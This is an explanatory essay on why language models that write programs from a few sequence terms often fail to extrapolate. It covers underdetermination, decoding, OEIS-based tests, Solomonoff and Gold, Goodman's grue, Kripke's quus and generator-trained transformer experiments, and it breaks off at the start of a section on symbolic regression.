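# Why language models that match a few examples of a pattern often fail to extrapolate beyond them

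## From a few terms to a program: the task and how failure is measured

Programming by example is the task of writing a program given only pairs of inputs and outputs. In the simplest case, a number sequence, the input is a position in a list and the output is the number at that position. A good program also gives the right numbers for positions past the end of the list. Large language models, which are neural networks that produce text and code piece by piece, often return programs that reproduce the whole list but go wrong soon after it. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 shows how this can happen.

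Doubling continues the list 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 32. The same five numbers also count the regions inside a circle when one to five points on it are joined in every possible pair by straight lines. Six points make at most 31 regions. The undivided disc is one region, each line adds one, and each crossing of two lines adds one more, provided that no three lines cross at the same spot. Each pair of points gives a line and each set of four points gives a crossing, so six points have 15 lines and 15 crossings, and 1 + 15 + 15 = 31. The sequence continues with 57, 99 and 163, as listed in *A000127* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public catalogue of such lists.

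Either idea makes a three-line program in Python, where `comb(n, k)` is the number of ways to choose k things out of n:

```python
def doubling(n):
    steps = n - 1
    return 2 ** steps
```

```python
from math import comb
def regions(n):
    return 1 + comb(n, 2) + comb(n, 4)
```

Both programs return 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 for n = 1 to 5, so they pass the same five checks. Each program expresses a rule, meaning a function or recurrence that gives a value for every position (a recurrence computes each term from earlier ones). The five numbers are the shown terms. A program fits if it reproduces all of them, and it extrapolates if it also gives the correct later terms. Both programs fit, but which of them extrapolates depends on where the shown terms came from, and that cannot be determined from the terms alone. This problem is called underdetermination, and it arises for any finite list of terms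 because infinitely many rules fit the list.

The region counts match the powers of two up to 16 because both can be read from Pascal's triangle, where each number is the sum of the two above it. If the single 1 at the top is row 1, row n has n entries. The whole row adds up to a power of two, and its first five entries add up to the number of regions. Rows 1 to 5 have at most five entries, so the two sums are equal. Row 6 is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, and leaving out the last 1 gives 31 instead of 32.

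Spacing the points evenly gives a third continuation. With six points, the three longest lines then meet at the centre instead of enclosing a small triangle, which leaves 30 regions. OEIS's *Place n equally-spaced points around a circle* lists the counts for this version.

| Position n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
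| Regions, greatest possible | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 | 57 | 99 |
| Regions, evenly spaced points | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 30 | 57 | 88 |

Position 6 is a distinguishing input, meaning one on which programs that all fit the given terms produce different outputs. At position 7, the doubling program's output differs from that of the other two, which produce the same output.

### How a model gets from terms to code

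A language model works on tokens, items from a fixed vocabulary, so the first step is to turn the shown terms into tokens. *Deep Symbolic Regression for Recurrent Sequences* (d'Ascoli, Kamienny and colleagues, 2022) describes a small model built only for this task. It encodes each integer as a sign followed by digits in base 10,000, so 31 is a plus sign and one digit, while 102,091 is a plus sign and two digits, 10 and 2,091. The model also writes the rule as a string of tokens, with each operator before the things it operates on. Doubling the previous term takes three tokens: multiply, 2, previous term. A general-purpose language model has a much larger vocabulary and can write its answer in Python, but it also reads the terms and writes the rule as tokens.

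At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the shown terms and the part of the program already written. These probabilities reflect its training data. A separate procedure must use them to produce a program, and there are several ways to do this.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step and produces a single program. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so repeated runs can produce different programs. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partly written programs, extending all of them and dropping the less probable ones at each step. Candidate programs are the programs that any of these methods produces for the same shown terms.

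The choice of decoding method matters when two rules fit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives 90% to doubling and 10% to regions at the token where the two programs above first differ. Greedy decoding will return doubling every time, so a model can give some weight to the right rule and still never output it. Ten independent samples have about a 65% chance (1 minus 0.9 to the tenth power) of including the regions program at least once. A beam that keeps two candidates will keep both programs at that token, though it may drop one later.

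An interpreter, the software that executes code, can then run each candidate program on the positions of the shown terms, which reveals every program that doesn't fit. Choosing among the programs that do fit requires a further criterion, such as the probability the model assigns to each program or the program's length. d'Ascoli and colleagues use greedy decoding by default. For sequences from the encyclopedia, they keep a beam of ten candidates and rank them by how closely each reproduces the shown terms, rather than by the usual measure, probability.

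In *Learning Program Synthesis for Integer Sequences from Scratch*, Gauthier and Urban (2022) use a neural network to guide a search instead of having it write out a program from start to finish. The search assembles programs from the constants 0, 1 and 2, two variables, basic arithmetic, a conditional and three kinds of loop. When the search reaches its time limit, the system runs all the programs, compares their outputs with the catalogue, and keeps the shortest match for each sequence. Every program it accepts therefore fits the catalogued terms, which is not guaranteed for a program taken directly from a decoder.

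A model can also predict the next numbers directly, without writing a program. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained a "numeric" model of this kind alongside their "symbolic" one, with a similar architecture. Its output is the digits of the later terms, and it can be right about a sequence that has no tidy formula. But it provides no rule to inspect or run on the shown terms, so the check that filters out bad candidate programs is not available. A correct program also gives every later term, as far as time and memory allow. General-purpose models fall between the two types, because they can describe a rule in words and then work out the next value themselves, without an interpreter.

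### The encyclopedia and the standard test

To test extrapolation, researchers need sequences whose later terms are known. Most of the work on integers takes them from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which Neil Sloane began in 1964 after he could find no formula for a sequence in his dissertation. According to the OEIS *Welcome*, an entry gives the beginning of a sequence and its name or description, often with formulas, programs and references, and a submission should be well-defined and ideally infinite. *Sequencelib* (Moreira and Stubbs, 2026) reports that the collection has more than 390,000 sequences and grows by about 10,000 a year.

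OEIS entries are useful for testing extrapolation because a sequence's definition exists independently of its listed terms. The definition "greatest number of regions" makes 31 right and 32 wrong, whichever a model is more likely to predict. Some entries are unsuitable, such as the one that lists the stops on a New York subway line, because no recurrence will produce the next stop. Short openings also cause problems for human users. OEIS's *FAQ* suggests searching with about six terms and warns that a common beginning such as 2, 3, 5, 7 has many possible continuations.

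An entry has room for only a few dozen terms because of a three-line limit, which OEIS's *Contributing a b-file or other file* explains as a leftover from the days of punched cards. Longer lists go into a b-file, a plain text file with one position and one term per line. The most common length is 10,000 terms, though the b-file for the circle regions runs to n = 1,000. OEIS's *B file* notes that if nobody has uploaded a b-file for a sequence, the server generates one from the terms already on display. An automated test that downloads such a file will have no later terms to check.

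The standard test shows a model the first k terms of a sequence and checks its answer on the next m. d'Ascoli and colleagues show 15 or 25 terms of each OEIS sequence and check the next 1 or 10. They count an answer as correct only if the largest relative error across all m values is at most one part in ten billion, a tolerance meant mainly for their experiments with decimal numbers. Gauthier and Urban accept a program only if it reproduces every term in the OEIS entry, and where a long enough b-file exists, they then check 100 more terms.

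The value of k determines how many rival rules fit the shown terms. In the circle problem, doubling fits the first five terms but not the sixth. The value of m determines how many wrong rules the check catches. All m values must match because a single position may not distinguish two rules. The two versions of the circle problem, for example, give the same count at positions 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15, so a test of only one of those positions would accept a program for either version as correct for the other.

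No fixed m is large enough for every case. In an early run, Gauthier and Urban's system produced a program that lists prime numbers using Fermat's test in base 2, a shortcut that wrongly accepts 341, which is 11 × 31. Since 68 primes come before 341, a check of fifteen shown terms and ten later ones would miss the error. OEIS keeps an index of sequences "which agree for a long time but are different". Passing such a check is therefore evidence for a rule, but certainty requires a proof that the program matches the definition.

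### Four failures behind one wrong answer

When a later term comes out wrong, the test reports a miss and no more. At least four different things can have happened.

The model may have chosen a wrong rule that fits the given terms. Doubling, offered for the circle regions, is a simple example. Gauthier and Urban report a more extreme one for a simplified version of the Ackermann function, which is famous for how fast it grows. The OEIS entry for this version has only four terms, 1, 3, 7 and 61, because the fifth is too large to write out. Their system found a short program, built from Fibonacci-style additions, that returns exactly those four terms. The program correctly computes a different sequence, whose fifth value, 13,114,940,639,623, is far too small.

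The available language may also be unable to express the right rule. The integer model of d'Ascoli and colleagues writes recurrences with a handful of arithmetic operators, and they report that it cannot express the primes or the decimals of π. For such a sequence, any program the model returns will be wrong for some terms, however well it chooses between candidates. A limit on running time can also rule out a correct program. Gauthier and Urban's language can express an exact list of the primes, using a test their system discovered, but the resulting program doesn't finish within the time allowed and so never counts as a solution.

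Then there is code that merely stores the shown values. Such code is a lookup table, and it passes the same five checks as the two programs at the start:

```python
def stored(n):
    shown = [1, 2, 4, 8, 16]
    return shown[n - 1] if n <= 5 else 0
```

Storage is sometimes harder to spot. The recurrence "each term equals the term five places back", with the shown terms as its starting values, looks like a rule and fits those terms, but it only repeats 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 forever. Any recurrence that reaches five places back will fit five shown terms, because all five are given as starting values and none are computed. A fit is therefore informative only for terms beyond the starting values.

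Finally, the model may find the right rule but apply it incorrectly. For example, a model without an interpreter might state the formula for the circle regions correctly but calculate 14 crossings for six points instead of 15, and so answer 30 instead of 31. An interpreter prevents such arithmetic slips but not every error in execution. A program may start counting positions at 0 when the sequence starts at 1. It may also use floating-point numbers, the computer's format for decimals, which stop being exact for whole numbers above about nine quadrillion. A program that uses them can fit every shown term and fail only when the terms grow large.

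The four are hard to tell apart from the answer alone. The arithmetic slip produces 30, but 30 is also the correct count for evenly spaced points, so we can't tell from the number whether the model had the right rule.

The failures a study can detect depend on what the researchers control and record. If they record only the predicted numbers, as with a numeric model, they can measure how often extrapolation fails but can say little about why. If the system returns a program and a separate interpreter runs it, the model's own arithmetic can't cause the error, and anyone who reads the code can look for stored values. When d'Ascoli and colleagues generate sequences, they use the same operators that the symbolic model uses in its answers, so the model could always have written the right rule. They have no such guarantee for sequences from the OEIS. When a general-purpose model answers in prose,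 researchers have to get the rule and the value separately and run the rule by machine to distinguish a wrong rule from a calculation error.

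## Theory: why finitely many terms never fix a rule

Doubling has endlessly many rivals like the circle regions, and they agree with it for as many terms as anyone cares to list. Write C(a, b) for Python's `comb(a, b)`, which is zero when b is larger than a. Each whole number k then gives a rule:

R_k(n) = C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, k)

R_k(n) is the sum of the first k + 1 entries in row n of Pascal's triangle, so it equals 2^(n−1) up to position k + 1. It falls one short at the next position and further short after that. R_4 is the rule for the circle regions, which first fall short at position 6. R_2 and R_3 are just as natural, since they count the most pieces that n − 1 straight cuts can produce from a pancake and a cake, respectively.

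| Position n | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R_3 | 8 | 15 | 26 | 42 | 64 |
| R_4 (circle regions) | 8 | 16 | 31 | 57 | 99 |
| R_5 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 63 | 120 |
| R_6 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 127 |
| Doubling | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |

Suppose the shown terms are powers of two. A fifth term of 16 rules out R_3, and a sixth term of 32 rules out R_4. Each new term removes one more member of the family and leaves infinitely many. After a thousand terms, doubling still fits, and so do R_999, R_1000 and all the later members.

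If the sixth term is 31 instead, it rules out doubling and every member from R_5 onwards, leaving only R_4. Six terms then fix the rule within this family, but many rules outside the family also fit those terms.

### Any number can come next

C(n−1, 5) is zero at positions 1 to 5 and equals 1 at position 6. Adding a multiple of it to the circle rule therefore leaves the first five terms alone and moves the sixth to any chosen value v:

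```python
def any_next(n, v):
    return regions(n) + (v - 31) * comb(n - 1, 5)
```

With v = 42 this program returns 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 42, 123. With v = 32 it computes R_5. With v = 30 it matches the count for evenly spaced points at position 6, but gives 51 at position 7, where that count is 57.

The same trick works on any list. If a rule f fits m shown terms, then f(n) + c × C(n−1, m) fits them too, and its next value is f(m+1) + c. Since c can be any whole number, so can the next term. Adding a multiple of C(n−1, m+1) then sets the term after that without changing the earlier ones, and so on. Even if the next hundred terms were chosen at random, some polynomial would produce the whole list. Finding such a polynomial is called interpolation.

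Only an assumption about the kind of rule can narrow the possible rules to one. If we assume a polynomial of degree four or less, the five terms 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 determine it, and the next term is 31. If we assume that each term is a fixed multiple of the one before, the first two terms determine the rule, and the term after 16 is 32.

A limit on program length is also an assumption of this sort. It leaves finitely many programs, so some finite number of terms is enough to distinguish all those that express different rules. That number can be far larger than any test uses. In a language where `R(n,k)` is a built-in function, `R(n,1000)` is only three characters longer than `R(n,4)`, but 1,002 terms are needed to distinguish it from doubling.

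### What the prior decides

Since a fit cannot settle the matter, a learner needs some way to weigh the rules that fit. Li and Vitanyi describe inductive reasoning as re-assigning a probability, or credibility, to a law, which is a broader idea than inferring a single law. Bayes's formula gives the new probability of a rule r once the terms are in:

P(r | terms) = P(r) × P(terms | r) / P(terms)

P(r) is the prior, the learner's probability for the rule before it sees any terms. P(terms | r) is the probability of seeing these terms if r is the rule. If the rule is exact and the list gives its first few values, this is 1 when the rule fits and 0 when it doesn't. P(terms) is the total prior of all the rules that fit, and is the same for every r. So the probability of a rule that misses even one term drops to zero, and the probabilities of the rules that fit are all scaled up by the same factor.

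In an invented example, a learner who has seen no terms gives doubling a probability of 10% and the circle regions 0.1%, so the odds are 100 to 1. All the other rules that begin 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 share another 0.1%, and rules that begin differently share the remaining 89.8%. Seeing the five terms eliminates the rules that begin differently. Doubling rises to about 98% and the circle regions to about 1%, but the odds between them are still 100 to 1.

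The learner has become much more confident in doubling, even though all five terms fit the circle-region rule equally well. Its confidence rose because the terms ruled out other rules, and the prior alone determined how much of their probability went to each remaining rule. A sixth term would separate the two, because 31 would rule out doubling and 32 would rule out the circle regions.

If a rule's prior is zero, the formula keeps its probability at zero no matter how many matching terms are shown. This is true of the primes in the integer model of d'Ascoli and colleagues, which has no way of expressing them. The right prior also depends on where the list came from. Someone who knows that a puzzle-setter likes traps has good reason to give the circle regions a prior above 0.1%.

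### Shorter programs, and shorter in what language

Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to serve for every sequence. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) traces the problem back to the 1956 Dartmouth meeting on artificial intelligence. John McCarthy thought that every mathematical problem could be stated as finding an input from which a given machine computes a desired output. Solomonoff offered an exception, the problem of predicting how a sequence continues from its start. McCarthy then wondered whether one could take a machine that produces the start and trust whatever it produces next. The discussion ended there, without a way to choose among the many machines that produce the same start.

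In a 1960 report, Solomonoff gave each sequence a weight of 2^−n, where n is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that makes a general-purpose computer print the sequence. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he used the lengths of such programs to set the prior in Bayes's formula.

In the modern version, the computer runs a random string of 0s and 1s instead of a program someone wrote, and a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n. The probability that the output begins with x, written M(x), is the sum of 2^−n over all the programs that print x. The predicted probability that y comes next is M(xy) / M(x). Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short programs dominate, but a rule that several short programs express gets weight from all of them. The odds of 100 to 1 in the example above correspond to a difference in program length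 of less than seven bits, which is less than one character of text at eight bits per character.

Python expressions make a rough illustration:

| Expression | Characters | Value at n = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| `2**(n-1)` | 8 | 32 |
| `[16,1,2,4,8][n%5]` | 17 | 1 |
| `1+comb(n,2)+comb(n,4)` | 21 | 31 |

All three fit 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The middle one is a lookup table that repeats the five values forever (`n%5` is the remainder when n is divided by 5). At eight bits a character, doubling is 104 bits shorter than the circle-region formula, which gives odds of about 2 × 10^31 to 1 in its favor. The lookup table is also favored over the circle formula, by about four billion to one, because storing so few values takes less space than writing that formula. A table for seven terms of the circle problem needs 23 characters, while the formula still needs 21, so from there on the formula is shorter.

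These odds depend on the language. If `R(n,k)` is built in, the circle regions become `R(n,4)` and doubling becomes `R(n,n)`, which adds up the whole row. Both now take six characters, so the odds are even. Solomonoff, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, lists subjectivity among the properties of the method.

Solomonoff also showed that this dependence is limited. A program written for one general-purpose machine will run on another if a translator precedes it. The translator adds a fixed number of bits, so changing machines can lower the weight of any sequence by at most a fixed factor. In Python, the translator for the example is the definition of `R`, which takes about fifty characters. That is short compared with a file of 10,000 terms, but it is five times as long as the text "1,2,4,8,16". With so few terms, the choice of language can outweigh all the evidence from the terms.

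If some program of K bits prints the true sequence, M will give the true next symbol less than an even chance fewer than K times in the whole infinite sequence. This is because M gives every opening of the sequence a probability of at least 2^−K. That probability is the product of the probabilities M gave each symbol in turn, and K probabilities below one half would push the product below 2^−K. Solomonoff later proved a related theorem for sequences that involve chance. Neither result limits when the mistakes happen, and they may all come straight after the shown terms.

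Nobody can compute M exactly, because no general method can determine which programs will ever print the shown terms. Gács and Vitányi therefore treat M as an ideal that can guide practical prediction. Gauthier and Urban follow the same principle when they keep the shortest matching program their search has found, but within one small language and one time limit.

### A learner that arrives without knowing it

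In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied what a learner can achieve from an endless sequence of examples. In his setting, which *Language Generation in the Limit* restates, the learner guesses the target after each example. If every guess after some finite step is correct, the learner has identified the target in the limit.

Gold's best-known result concerns languages, meaning sets of strings. An opponent lists the strings of an unknown language one by one, and the learner must identify the language. Gold proved this impossible in general, even for the regular languages, which very simple machines can recognise. The learner can fail because, if it guesses too large a language, no string in the list will contradict the guess. Johnson (2004) notes that many people see the theorem as a mathematical version of an argument about how children learn to speak, and that people disagree about exactly what it shows.

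A number sequence is easier, because a wrong rule gives a wrong value at some position, and the learner eventually sees that position. Suppose the learner has a list of rules, each of which returns a value at every position, and always guesses the first rule that fits the terms seen so far. If the list contains a correct rule, only finitely many wrong rules come before the first correct one. Once the terms have ruled those out, the learner guesses the correct rule and never changes its guess. The method needs such a list, however, and no program can produce one that includes every computable sequence.

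It also gives no signal of success. Suppose a learner has seen a thousand powers of two and guesses that the rule is doubling. The guess may be right, but if the rule is R_1000, it will fail two terms later. The first thousand terms are the same under both rules, so the learner can't use them to tell which rule is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) makes this point with a phrase from William James: "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer.

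### Goodman's grue

In lectures given in London in 1953, the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the problem of rival rules extends beyond mathematics to ordinary observation. He called something "grue" if someone examines it before a future time t and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" implies that emeralds first examined after t will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" implies that they will be blue.

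Hume explained prediction as a habit formed by past regularities. Goodman (1983), in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, objected that this leaves open which regularities form the habit: "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." For example, every word his audience had heard so far came before the final sentence of his lecture. This regularity had no exceptions, but he hoped it would not lead them to expect that every later word would also come before that sentence.

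Whether a color word's definition mentions a time depends on which words are taken as basic, so that isn't a reason to dismiss "grue". Suppose people start with "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if examined before t and green otherwise. They can define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so their definition of "green" mentions a time. The built-in `R(n,k)` reversed program lengths in the same way, making a rule that looked complicated in one vocabulary short in another.

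Goodman argued that the line between good and bad predictions depends on how people have described and anticipated the world in words. He called a hypothesis projectible, meaning fit to extend to new cases, if it has support, no counterexamples and some cases still untested, and if better-established hypotheses override every hypothesis that conflicts with it. For 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, this test favours doubling because people have used it far more often than the circle formula. The test is in effect a prior built from past usage. It gives the wrong answer for the circle, and Goodman called his definition provisional and the projectibility it confers presumptive.

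Learning theory can defend "green" without relying on usage. Suppose the only serious possibilities are that all emeralds are green or that they are grue for some time t. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two methods. One guesses green until a blue emerald turns up and then switches to the right version of grue, so it ends up correct in every case. The other always guesses the next version of grue that is still possible, so it never guesses green, even if all emeralds are green. *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry* finds that efficient methods also project green.

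Doubling and the R_k family have the same structure. A learner that guesses doubling until the first shortfall will reach the right rule after changing its guess at most once. One that always guesses the smallest R_k that fits will never reach doubling. But the defence depends on which rules are candidates. If the candidates are instead R_4 and all the rules R_4(n) + C(n−1, m) with m equal to 5 or more, they all begin 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and the same reasoning leads to R_4 and a next term of 31. The Stanford entry acknowledges this dependence and mentions versions of Goodman's riddle in which the analysis favours grue.

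### Kripke's quus and held-out tests

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke moved the problem from predicting things to following rules. In his example, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57. The answer seems to be 125, but a sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", where x quus y is x + y if both numbers are below 57 and is 5 otherwise. All the person's past sums fit both rules, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 the right answer rather than 5.

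We can eventually find out which prediction about emeralds was right by looking at them. Kripke's sceptic asks instead what fact makes "plus" the rule the person was following all along. Replying that adding means counting two heaps together doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies this to language models, with the training data in place of the person's past sums. Researchers usually check what a model has learned by testing it on examples kept out of training, and sometimes on examples chosen to differ from the training data, such as longer numbers. Barman and colleagues argue that such a test only adds another finite set of cases, so passing it doesn't establish that the model has acquired the rule. They also suspect that many tests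 meant to differ from the training data are still too close to it to be informative. They think researchers should examine whether a model can form a general rule and keep applying it as the inputs grow, and they run their own experiments along these lines.

This is correct as a claim about proof. R_1000 illustrates it, since a model could match doubling on a thousand terms and still have the wrong rule. Held-out tests are still useful, because each correct later term rules out every rule that gives a different value there. This is why a test with larger inputs is more useful than one with more inputs of the same size. The experiments that Barman and colleagues propose are also finite, so the sceptic could raise the same doubt about them.

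The argument doesn't support their second lesson, that we should not expect models to have learned to follow rules from finite usage. People have finite histories too, and if underdetermination kept a learner from acquiring addition, nobody would have acquired it. We need experiments to find out whether a particular network has.

It is clearer which rule a program follows than which rule a person or network follows, because once its language is defined, the program has a definite output at every position where it finishes. Everyone who runs the code relies on the same interpreter, although Kripke's sceptic could still ask what fixes the meaning of the language. For programming by example, the open question is whether the program's rule is the intended one.

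### Four replies to the sceptic

Philosophers have offered several answers to Kripke, and Barman and colleagues consider how far four of them help with language models.

Dispositions are the most obvious candidate for what fixes the rule. A person who has never added 68 and 57 may still be disposed to answer 125, and a trained model has definite probabilities for inputs it has never met. Barman and colleagues reply that this raises the same question again, since nothing shows that the disposition is for plus rather than quus. That reply is inadequate for a model, because anyone can run it on 68 + 57 and check the answer. But a model's disposition includes its mistakes. If a model drops a carry in every forty-digit sum, we can't tell from its disposition whether it follows addition badly or some other rule perfectly. The disposition also covers only inputs short enough for the model to read.

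An inductive bias is a built-in preference for some rules over others. Barman and colleagues cite a proof that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can in principle carry out any computable procedure, but they object that this doesn't show a model will learn the right one. The objection is fair, because a model may be able to express a rule without preferring it. But an inductive bias is a prior, and by Bayes's formula only a prior can favour one rule over another when both fit the examples equally well. An inductive bias can therefore explain how a learner succeeds, but it doesn't guarantee success. A bias towards doubling helps with most lists that start 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 but leads to the wrong answer on the circle.

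Gold showed that a learner can be guaranteed to reach the right rule eventually. Barman and colleagues object that this result assumes words keep the same meaning as the examples accumulate, which is exactly what Kripke's sceptic disputes. That is a good objection to using Gold's result against Kripke, but it matters less for integer sequences, where the definition in the encyclopedia keeps the meaning fixed. A more practical limit for those sequences is that the guarantee requires an endless supply of terms, and a test stops after fifteen or twenty-five.

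Kripke answers that a speaker's response counts as correct because it survives correction by a community, and no private fact about the speaker needs to back it up. Barman and colleagues argue that other people keep correcting a speaker, while a model under test is compared only with a fixed record of past judgements. They add that shared practice settles which answer is correct but doesn't explain what ability produces it. The OEIS is an example of shared practice. Its contributors and editors agree on a definition, which makes 31 the right sixth term for the circle regions, but a model that sees only the first five terms has no access to that agreement.

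### Logically open but often guessable

Extrapolation can still succeed, even though every finite list of terms fits more than one rule. Whether someone could reasonably guess the intended rule depends on the list and on where it came from.

Imagine a source where 99 out of 100 lists that begin 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 continue by doubling. A learner that always answers 32 will be right 99 times in 100, and no other answer does better, so its one mistake is bad luck. Now suppose the learner sees ten terms of the circle problem, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31, 57, 99, 163, 256, and returns a lookup table that repeats them. Logic alone can't exclude the table, since it fits, but the circle formula also gives every term and is 14 characters shorter, so choosing the table is the learner's own mistake.

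More terms make a large difference because short programs can produce only a tiny fraction of long lists. There are 10^40 lists of twenty whole numbers between 0 and 99, but fewer than 4 × 10^19 programs of up to 64 bits, or eight characters. Each program prints at most one such list, so fewer than one list in 10^20 has a program that short. A match between a long list and a very short program is therefore almost never an accident. The argument fails for five numbers, because there are only 10^10 lists and far more programs than that.

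Even a long list of terms can fit several rules with short descriptions, such as doubling and `R(n,1000)`, and the choice between them then depends only on the prior. Solomonoff's prior has an explicit definition, but a language model's prior comes from training and exists only in the network's weights, so researchers have to infer it from the probabilities the model assigns to different continuations.

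## Experiments that vary the training data

Researchers can set the prior of a small network that they train from scratch, but not that of a model trained on web text. They write a program, called a generator, that produces random rules and computes the first terms of each, and they train the network to infer the rule from its terms. Because of the way training scores its answers, the network learns how likely each rule is from how often the generator produces it.

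### How the generator becomes the prior

Each training example pairs a list of terms x with the rule r that produced it. The network gives the written rule a probability q(r | x), the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. The cross-entropy loss on that example is −log q(r | x). The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Training changes the network's weights to lower the average loss.

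Over a long run of examples, the same terms can come up with different rules. Let P(r | x) be the share of rule r among the examples whose terms are x. The average loss on those examples is

−Σ P(r | x) log q(r | x) = H(x) + Σ P(r | x) log [P(r | x) / q(r | x)]

where the sums run over all the rules. H(x) depends only on the generator, so training can't change it. The last sum is never negative, and it is zero only when q(r | x) equals P(r | x) for every rule. Training therefore pushes the network towards the shares in the data. Those shares are the posterior that Bayes's formula gives when the generator's frequencies are the prior.

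Take a generator with only two rules that begin 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and suppose it produces those terms from doubling nine times as often as from the circle regions. If the network gives doubling a probability of q, its average loss on those terms is −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q):

| Probability given to doubling | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2.08 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

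The loss is lowest when the network gives doubling a probability of 0.9. A higher probability raises the average loss, because the loss becomes so large on the one example in ten that follows the circle-region rule. If the researchers swap the two frequencies but keep the same five terms, network and training method, the best probability for doubling drops to 0.1 and greedy decoding follows the circle-region rule instead.

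This argument assumes that the network reaches the lowest possible loss, which real training only approaches. The loss also covers only the lists that the generator produces. No training example corrects the network's answers on other lists, so those answers depend on how the network generalizes.

### Random recurrences

d'Ascoli and colleagues applied this method to recurrences. To make one example, their generator picks a number of operators from 1 to 10 and arranges them in a random tree. The operators come from a short list that includes addition, multiplication and remainder. The ends of the branches are constants, the position n or earlier terms, each with probability one third, and the earlier terms can lie up to six places back. The generator then draws starting values between −10 and 10 and computes 5 to 30 further terms, stopping early if a term exceeds 10^100 or an operation has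 no defined result. A tree with one operator might be "2 times the previous term", and a starting value of 3 would then give 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on.

The network is a transformer with eight encoder layers that process the terms and eight decoder layers that generate the rule. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained it with cross-entropy loss on at least 1.25 billion examples, in rounds of five million.

This loss does not reward short formulas. They expected simple answers only because the generator produces simple formulas more often. Few formulas have one operator and very many have ten, so any particular short formula comes up far more often than any particular long one. This resembles Solomonoff's prior, but it depends on the generator's design.

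The random starting values also make rules that store terms less probable. Doubling needs one starting value, and 1 has a 1 in 21 chance of being drawn from the whole numbers between −10 and 10. A recurrence that reaches four places back needs four starting values, and any particular set of four has about a 1 in 194,000 chance. The rule "each term equals the term five places back" can never produce 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 in this generator, because 16 is too large to be a starting value. The generator's posterior therefore gives more probability to rules that compute most of the shown terms, even though the loss includes no penalty for storage.

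These were the integer results for the symbolic model, which writes a rule, and the numeric one, which doesn't:

| Test | Symbolic | Numeric |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, up to 5 operators, next ten terms | 92.7% | 83.6% |
| Generated, up to 10 operators, next ten terms | 78.4% | 70.3% |
| OEIS, 15 shown terms, next term | 33.4% | 53.1% |
| OEIS, 15 shown terms, next ten terms | 19.2% | 27.4% |
| OEIS, 25 shown terms, next ten terms | 21.3% | 29.5% |

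The symbolic model can't have memorized most of its answers to the generated sequences, because there are far more formulas with over four operators than there were training examples. Some of its errors may be unavoidable, since two different rules can generate the same opening terms. d'Ascoli and colleagues don't calculate the generator's exact posterior, so we can't tell from their figures how many errors come from this ambiguity and how many from poor learning.

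The OEIS test used 10,000 sequences that the encyclopedia labels "easy", meaning only that there is some logic for finding the next terms. When the symbolic model was given 15 terms and predicted the next one correctly, it got at least one of the following nine terms wrong more than 40% of the time.

d'Ascoli and colleagues attribute the low scores to the many OEIS sequences that have no analytic formula. The numeric model's results support this, because it doesn't need a formula and it beat the symbolic model on the OEIS after losing to it on generated sequences. But the prior may matter too. Ten more shown terms should rule out many rival rules, yet they raised the symbolic model's score on ten later terms by only 2.1 points. This would make sense if the right rule often had almost no probability under the generator, or if the model had no way to write it.

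A test that changed only the starting values, not the rules, gives clearer evidence. When d'Ascoli and colleagues drew starting values from between −100 and 100 instead of −10 and 10, the symbolic model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 30.5%, counting predictions within 1% as correct. The numeric model's accuracy fell much less. The generator never starts the doubling recurrence at 57, so it gives the list 57, 114, 228 probability zero under that rule. Even matching the generator's posterior perfectly would therefore not lead a network to answer "double the previous term". Part of the remaining 30.5% probably comes from formulas that use no earlier terms, which starting values don't affect.

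Training on noisy sequences can make a model much more accurate on noisy sequences but somewhat less accurate on clean ones. In sequences of decimal numbers, random errors of about 10% in the shown terms cut the symbolic model's accuracy from 43.3% to 0.9%. A model trained on terms with errors of up to that size scored 31.9% on the noisy sequences and 38.4% on clean ones.

In the failures that d'Ascoli and colleagues plot, the wrong formulas miss the shown terms as well as the later ones, so running a formula on the shown terms would reveal the error. When a system adjusts its formula to fit those terms, this check can miss the error.

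### Formulas that fit nearby and fail far away

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that matches given inputs and outputs, usually decimal numbers. Researchers can give a method points from one range of inputs and test its formula on another. D'Ascoli and colleagues followed their work on recurrences with E2E, a transformer for this task. After E2E writes a formula, a numerical optimizer adjusts the constants to fit the given points as closely as possible, so a formula of the wrong form can still fit them well.

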